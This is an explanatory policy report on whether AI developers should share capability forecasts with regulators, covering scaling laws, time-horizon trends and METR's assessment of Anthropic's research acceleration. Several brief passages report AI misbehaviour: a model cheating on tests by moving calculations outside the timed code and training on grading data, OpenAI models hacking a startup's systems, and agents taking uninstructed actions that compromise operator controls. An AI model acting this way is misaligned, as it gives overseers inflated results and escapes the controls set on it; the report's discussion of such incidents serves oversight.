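# Sharing AI Developers' Capability Forecasts with Regulators

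## What a capability forecast is and why officials want one

A capability forecast is a dated statement of what a future artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, ideally with a probability. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make such forecasts for their own use because they have to buy computing power and prepare safeguards before a model exists. Some researchers and governments want developers to share these forecasts with officials. In this report, an official is anyone in government who receives a forecast and may act on it, even if their institution cannot make rules.

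Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that officials want capability forecasts mainly for lead time, the interval between a warning and the arrival of the capability it warns of. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model when the company announced it in a blog post, and could then only react. With some months' notice, a cybersecurity agency can prepare defences, and a government testing team can have staff free when the model is ready.

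Developers create a model through a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Compute is the amount of calculation in the run, measured in arithmetic operations. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's error and the compute and data used to train it. These let developers forecast the error of a large model by extrapolating from small training runs. To find out what the finished model can do, they test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

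### The parts of a forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer sends an official this (invented) forecast:

> There is a 70% chance that by 30 June 2027 we will have a model that completes at least half of a fixed set of 100 network-intrusion tasks without human help. Each task takes a skilled professional about 40 hours. We assume that our next training run starts by February and uses at least 5 × 10^26 operations. We base the estimate on three small trial runs and on our last four models' scores on the same tasks.

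The capability is network intrusion without human help, and the threshold is half of the 100 tasks. This is equivalent to predicting a time horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the forecast said only "much better at hacking", two honest people could disagree in July about whether it had come true. The precise threshold still covers only the 100 tasks, and the official cares about attacks on real networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap in programming, where 90% accuracy on a benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software.

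The date in a capability forecast is when the developer will have the model, which may be months before the public gets it. In between, the developer uses the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. An official who knew only the release date would not know about this period.

The official can use the probability to decide how much weight to put on the other outcome. "We expect" could mean 55% or 95%, which call for different preparations. The official can also use numerical forecasts to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% should happen about seven times in ten, so one miss in June would prove little. If only two of ten such forecasts came true, the official would have good reason to suspect overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would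 do that badly roughly once in 600 series of ten, provided the outcomes were independent.

A forecast may also depend on conditions, such as the date a training run starts. If a condition isn't met, the forecast lapses and nobody learns whether the developer was right, so a developer that attaches enough conditions can never be proved wrong. Officials still have reason to want some conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, because decision-makers have underused forecasts that do not show how their own choices would change the outcome.

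Finally, an official can examine the evidence behind the forecast. Belfield suggests comparing the expected capability with the length of the training run, the compute and the size of the dataset. Scaling laws imply that these should be in some proportion to one another, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask further questions.

### Three ranges

The invented forecast looks about seven months ahead, to the developer's next model. By that stage the company has usually decided how much compute and which data to use, and it may already have early results from the training run. It does not know which particular skills the compute and data will produce.

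A forecast of the next risk tier covers roughly the next one to three years. A risk tier, such as one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels or Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, is a predefined level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards. Developers may build several models before reaching the next tier, including some that nobody has designed yet, and better methods can make inputs such as compute a poor guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if algorithms keep improving at the upper bound of current estimates, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. An official who tracked only compute would then expect the next tier later than it arrives.

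Broad milestones are even harder to forecast. An automated AI researcher, a system that could carry out AI research without people, might arrive in a few years or in several decades, and forecasters define the term differently. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts disagree about AI timelines by orders of magnitude. Insiders, people at a developer with access to its unpublished results or plans, have data that is most relevant to the next model and much less relevant to discoveries nobody has made. A good record of forecasting months ahead is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about decades ahead, so officials have to assess insiders separately for each time range.

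### Forecasts, notices, test results and incident reports

The developer in the example might send officials several other documents about the same model that could easily be mistaken for a forecast. In February, it could notify them that the training run has begun. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Developers had to report on their training activities for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a notice covers only the inputs to training, so officials have to work out for themselves what the model may be able to do.

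In June the developer could send the result of an evaluation, a test of what an existing model can do. Many developers have made "if-then commitments", promises to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes the evaluations behind these promises as "tripwires rather than forecasts". A tripwire works even if nobody can predict AI progress, but it gives no warning before a model has the capability.

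An incident report might follow in August, after something had gone wrong. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US agencies published guidance in October 2026 that asks developers to voluntarily report "control incidents" and near misses. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on a novel capability or early test findings. A forecast fits voluntary sharing more easily, although the EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier.

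### The bodies that receive forecasts

In the EU, the recipient is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission explains that the Office can evaluate models, request information from their developers and impose sanctions. It has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US federal government, and it tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and older proposals call it the US AI Safety Institute. The current name follows President Trump's directive that agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells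 federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. But later in November it released a draft for public comment, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

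The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that studies what advanced models can do and tests ways to reduce their risks. Developers give it many models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it cannot legally compel them to. Its access looked uncertain after reports, mentioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute would also depend on developers' goodwill to get their capability forecasts.

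### How the proposal developed

The first version of the idea relied on public data. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to answer, among other questions, which applications might become possible in two to five years. They cited scaling laws as a rough guide to systems that did not yet exist, and compared them with Moore's law, which had helped planners anticipate the price of computation. Although Clark worked at Anthropic, a footnote explains that governments would look at what an ordinary customer could learn and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information.

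Developers then began to publish less, and OpenAI declined to disclose the compute and design behind GPT-4. After this, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post by Mulani and Whittlestone for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described a "foresight gap", meaning that the UK government could not see advances in AI capabilities coming. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would file "training run reports", containing test results and compute figures, ideally at least a month before training and again a month before release. Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought this insufficient, because a report can reach officials before training ends and can include results of tests that officials lack the expertise to run. They left most of the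 forecasting to the government, which would use the compute figures to predict future capabilities. They also worried that developers might avoid tests that could reveal risks, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the results.

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in which developers would tell governments about upcoming training runs and the tasks they expected a model to perform. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, but other developers and independent experts would also see evidence of dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, the recipient should be able to protect secrets, understand the information, act on it and stay independent. Independence is now an issue in the United States, where former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

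Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the public to learn about new AI capabilities as well. In Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they argued that "insight is not evenly distributed" because the most advanced research takes place inside a few companies that rarely publish it. They proposed that a developer disclose when it first observes a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. The US AI Safety Institute could share the news and keep the company anonymous. This would shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it would not be a forecast because the capability would already exist.

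Belfield started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. He listed what a developer could share before a training run, including the expected dates, compute and capability level, and whether that level will approach a risk threshold. He argued that sharing this would add little work, because companies should already have such predictions to keep their commitments. He accepted that some of the information is commercially sensitive and that training can produce surprises.

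Later papers propose other ways to learn what insiders know. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments interview or survey developers' technical staff, whose answers might differ from the company's official one. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites Belfield and calls for mandatory, rather than voluntary, reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

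On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the British prime minister a letter containing its own forecast. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the institute warned that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. It added that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments risk learning about them late. The institute acknowledged that it did not know when or how much progress would accelerate, and that many of its figures came from developers' internal estimates.

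Whether officials should rely on developers in this way depends on three claims. The first is that insiders know more about coming models than outsiders can infer from public data. The second is that officials would benefit from knowing what insiders know. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* favours testing what a state must be able to do across many possible futures over planning for the most likely one, and a state that had prepared in that way might gain little from a better forecast. The third is that commercial interest can push a developer's forecast up or down, which limits how far officials can rely on it.

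## What developers can see before anyone else

AI developers have several kinds of information that outsiders can only estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the fullest public descriptions of this information. Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). According to the list that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and forecasts of a future model's results. They also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

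### The private information

An outsider who extrapolates from released models is working with old data. The developer can test its newest model on the same benchmarks months before outsiders can, and if the score is above the trend, it can raise its forecast for every later date. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the technical report for Haiku 5.5, the company estimated that it was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

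Partial results from a training run mainly help a developer forecast timing. Weeks before the run ends, the developer can lower its forecast or move it to a later date if the model's error is falling more slowly than planned. Outsiders usually can't tell that a run has stalled or stopped. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the pause, outsiders might have expected its next model too early.

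Developers book compute in advance, so they know how large their next runs can be. Outsiders can see some of this too. Belfield points out that satellite images can show gas turbines beside a data centre, and he thinks a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training the most advanced models. But outsiders don't know when a run will start or how much of the cluster it will use. That matters because one run ten times as large as the last would justify a higher capability forecast than ten runs of the old size.

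Unpublished methods make a larger difference. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Suppose a developer's next run uses ten times as much compute as its last one, a year earlier. Matching the new run with the old methods would take 30 times as much compute as the last run by the low estimate, and 600 times as much by the high one. The developer can narrow this range by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them. Outsiders don't have the new methods, so they can't make this comparison and have to assume a figure.

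Failed experiments usually lower a forecast. Companies have little reason to publish them, so outsiders may read about a technique that worked in a small trial and never hear that it failed in a large one. Insiders can also use these failures to judge whether progress is about to slow, for example because data is running out. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

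### The gap between internal use and release

Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. All three were unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By then the July model had existed for at least three months, and Anthropic had trained two more before outsiders could test it. METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so a list of releases can leave out a model for years.

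The end of training is an imperfect starting point for measuring this gap, because staff may get a model earlier or later. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR recorded when most Anthropic employees gained access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, during the later stages of development. The company had set aside 24 hours to test that model for misaligned behaviour before giving it to staff more widely.

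Researchers can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. If this makes them faster, the next model will arrive sooner than an outsider would expect from past release dates. An official who wants to know how much faster they are working needs records of how staff use the models.

### How companies measure AI's share of research

Anthropic began publishing figures on its own AI development in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of the company's R&D (a measure Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index), the company's oversight of AI agents and its allocation of compute.

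Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives AI a high-level instruction and supervises while it completes most of the task. Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its work, including Slack messages. By this measure, its Claude models led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

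A rise this steep is a reason to expect faster research, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the models improve. If staff hand over the easiest tasks first, the index could climb while the hardest tasks still hold up the next model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard way to measure AI's share of the work and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that overrated AI's contribution would inflate the index, and outsiders couldn't detect the error without the underlying records.

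Anthropic also asks its staff how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if a project is half programming and half waiting for training runs, making the programming 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

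METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Both numbers are uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

Officials cannot easily compare Anthropic with its rivals on this point. OpenAI also published an update on automating research in September, and The Indian Express reports that the company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Officials can learn what OpenAI hopes to do from a target date, but with a series of measurements on a common scale, they could see whether the company is on course.

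### Where the advantage ends

Insiders know much less about other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Whatever the reason, an Anthropic researcher who assumed the whole industry was accelerating at the same rate as Anthropic could easily be wrong. Companies also have legal reasons not to compare plans. Belfield warns that private exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. An official who heard from several developers might predict better than any of them which will reach a capability first.

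Public data already show that the leading companies' models perform similarly. Stanford HAI (2026) found that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A model rated 25 points higher should win only about 54% of the votes. Officials can therefore infer, without inside information, that when one of these companies reaches a capability, others may soon follow.

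Developers have a partial advantage in forecasting adoption. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observed that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. But each provider sees only its own customers, and may not know that a hospital or bank is waiting for a budget or a rule change before it buys. Harm is even harder for developers to forecast. A developer may have a good idea of when its model will be able to break into a test network, but a national cybersecurity agency is more likely to know which real networks are poorly defended and who wants to attack them.

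### Could outsiders do as well with public data?

Outsiders may not need developers' private data if progress follows a steady trend, and METR's findings offer some support for this view. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, which is within that interval. In six months, Anthropic would make 11.4 months' worth of progress by METR's estimate and 10.2 by its own, and few officials would prepare differently because of that gap. METR's conclusions did not surprise thezvi, who thought they matched public trends and what the companies had been saying.

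But the 1.7 also came from Anthropic. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. They would have expected only six months' worth of progress in the next six months, about half of what METR's estimate implies. Brinsa notes that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Specialists had also underestimated the change. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

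Even with private data, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions made about the benchmarks, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So outsiders can probably forecast almost as well as insiders while a trend is steady. Insiders have the largest advantage just after the trend changes, when an official relying on the old trend would get the forecast wrong.

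Outsiders can also catch up when a company publishes its measurements. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside developers. This is a good reason to share that evidence, but a weaker reason to rely on the company's interpretation of it.

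### From the researcher to the official

The employees who write to governments may not be the ones who know most. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. A policy officer who wanted to brief an official would have to ask people like them, summarize a technical answer in a few sentences, and perhaps have an executive approve the wording.

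Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a detailed internal analysis can change when it is prepared for a wider audience. The public version described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

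An official who read only the public version would have had no reason to prepare for a figure above 2. The difference could affect a decision about safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

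A single company estimate can also hide disagreement. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, according to Brinsa. An official would want to know this before relying on the estimate. In the public version of METR's assessment, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. These are stronger reasons to withhold the evidence from competitors than from an official who can keep it secret.

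### What companies could report about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of questions for such reports. The questions would apply to any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Developers would describe each model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the rules for staff.

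Several of the questions would help an official make a forecast. Companies would report scores on benchmarks of AI research and programming, and describe how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of their public models. They would also report what share of their internal computation goes to the internal models, and whether those models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. If that period grew from hours to days between two reports, an official would have reason to expect faster research.

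Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four questions for companies that find the full list too burdensome. The questions cover the difference between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards in place, the worrying behaviours the company monitors, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

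Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports and that a developer could understate its models' risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later expose a false claim. They also point to a METR study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Such access would let an evaluator check some answers directly.

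The questions concern existing models, so an official would also need something like Belfield's list of planned training dates, compute and expected capabilities. Neither the questions nor the list covers unpublished methods or failed experiments. An official with all this information would know what the current models can do and how large the next run will be, but would still have to guess how much the developer's methods had improved.

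## How a developer turns internal data into a forecast

Many capability forecasts start from small training runs. The developer fits a curve to the error measured in these runs, extrapolates it to the run it is planning, and estimates what a model with the predicted error would be able to do. It then adds its staff's judgement and assigns a probability to the result. The later steps leave much more room for opinion than the early ones, which are close to routine engineering.

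### Fitting a curve to small runs

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Loss, the standard measure of their error, is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with a loss of 2.0 assigns the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean), and a model with a loss of 1.75 assigns it about 17%.

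To forecast a large model's loss, the developer trains small models of several sizes and records how each model's loss falls as training compute increases. The developer then takes the lowest loss any of them reached at each level of compute and fits a curve through those points. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) does this for runs of 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and notes that the result can depend on which runs and what range of compute are chosen.

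The usual curve is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L(C) is the predicted loss of a model trained with compute C. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which more compute cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.15, every hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss.

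Suppose a developer's small runs have a loss of 2.5 at 10^22 operations and 2.0 at 10^24, and that L∞ is 1.5. The reducible part of the loss has halved from 1.0 to 0.5, so it should halve again by 10^26 operations, giving a loss of 1.75. A developer that left out L∞ could fit a simpler curve to the same two points, with an exponent of about 0.05, and would predict 1.60. A third small run at 10^23 operations would hardly help the developer choose between the two curves, because they differ there by only about 0.03.

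Published laws show a similar contrast. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed them and found that nearly all studies without an irreducible term had an exponent of about 0.05, whereas the reducible loss alone can shrink with an exponent of about 0.15. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave one of the laws without the term and explained that it would eventually have to fail, because the law for compute contradicted the law for data at a scale far beyond the models in the study. The point where this happened was very sensitive to the exact exponents.

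### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI tested the method publicly on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term. It used this law to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using partial results, and it was very accurate.

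The company also tried to predict a capability. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, using the law

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is an average over a group of problems and α and k are positive constants. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

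The GPT-4 Technical Report left the 15 hardest coding problems out of its forecast and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The 15 omitted problems would have been the most interesting to an official, who wants warning of abilities that current models lack entirely.

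Some trends reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, so extrapolating the earlier scores would have produced a bad forecast. OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

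### Why capability is harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over many tokens, so it tends to fall smoothly, but many capability tests score a whole task as pass or fail. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will almost never finish. At 95% it will finish about 8% of its attempts, and at 99% about 61%. The model improves gradually at the individual steps, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer that has only the final scores of its small models has no trend to extrapolate, although it may find one if it scores the steps separately.

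Researchers have had mixed success in predicting capability from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that task accuracy is hard to forecast because an average loss hides which tokens a model has learned to predict, and because no simple formula fits every task. Some scores rise steadily, some level off and some fall. It proposes a second neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. It also worked for model families outside its training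 data. These models were all public, however, so a developer planning a much larger run would be using the network outside the range where anyone has tested it.

The same model can score very differently depending on how people use it. One factor is the length of its prompt, which *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses alongside training compute to forecast performance. Another is the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, check its results and try again.

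Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a test in which Claude models have to make a low-level program run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. So the same model missed the eight-hour mark with one scaffold and passed the 40-hour mark with the other. A forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold could turn out right or wrong depending on which one the tester uses.

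Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the top. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, because a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research very much. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them, and the company concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model was below its risk thresholds. The model also found two new ways to cheat. In one test it moved calculations out of the part of the program that Anthropic was timing, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the data meant for grading that model. A developer that missed such cheating would base its forecast on an inflated score. Anthropic's staff checked the best scores by hand.

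### Forecasting agents without the loss

Outsiders usually don't know a new model's loss, but they can look for patterns in published scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They tried six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models. They then used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer its answers to other models', and used that rating to predict its benchmark scores.

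In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that agents with less careful set-up would solve 54%. It cautioned that these figures might be too low because they did not account for recent gains from giving models more computation at the time of use. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high, a fairly small error for a forecast made almost a year ahead from public data, on a benchmark where scores had been rising quickly.

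### Reinforcement learning

The GPT-4 law describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which software rewards the model for good outputs such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. The gains from RL follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve was more stable than a power law for predicting pass rates:

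R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after the developer has used compute C on this stage, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R0 and A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, when progress was less regular. The test problems are also of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit is only weak evidence about other skills.

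The ceiling is difficult to estimate before the curve starts to flatten. Suppose a developer doubles its RL compute twice and measures pass rates of 40%, 50% and 60%. A straight line that rises ten points with each doubling fits all three points, but so does an S-shaped curve with R0 at 20%, the ceiling A at 80% and B at 1. After three more doublings, the straight line gives a pass rate of 90% and the S-shaped curve about 76%. If a pass rate of 80% marks a risk tier, the model reaches that tier after two more doublings on the straight line, whereas the S-shaped curve approaches 80% without ever reaching it.

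*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this problem in real training runs. Both types of curve matched the scores well over the range used for fitting, but later tests showed that neither was consistently better at extrapolating across training runs and benchmarks. An average of five benchmarks also changed more smoothly than some of the individual scores, so a developer could fit the average well and still mispredict the skill an official is worried about.

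### Extrapolating a time horizon

To look beyond the next model, a developer can extrapolate a trend across many models. METR publishes a widely used trend in time horizons. It gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and usually lets the model try each one eight times. It then fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly its success falls as the tasks get longer. As one of the method's main authors explained for METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. The required success rate makes a large difference too: Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

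METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a table from January, lists a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer might want to know when a model will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That is 10,020 minutes, or 31 times as long, which is almost exactly five doublings. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes, and is shorter for more recent models because progress has sped up. The dates below are counted from the releases of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

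| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 320 minutes to 167 hours | Date, starting from Opus 4.5 | Date, starting from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 975 days | July 2028 | February 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates projected from Opus 4.5 are 17 months apart, and the data alone cannot show which rate will continue. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow so quickly. Insiders know their own company's share, so they can judge this argument better than outsiders can.

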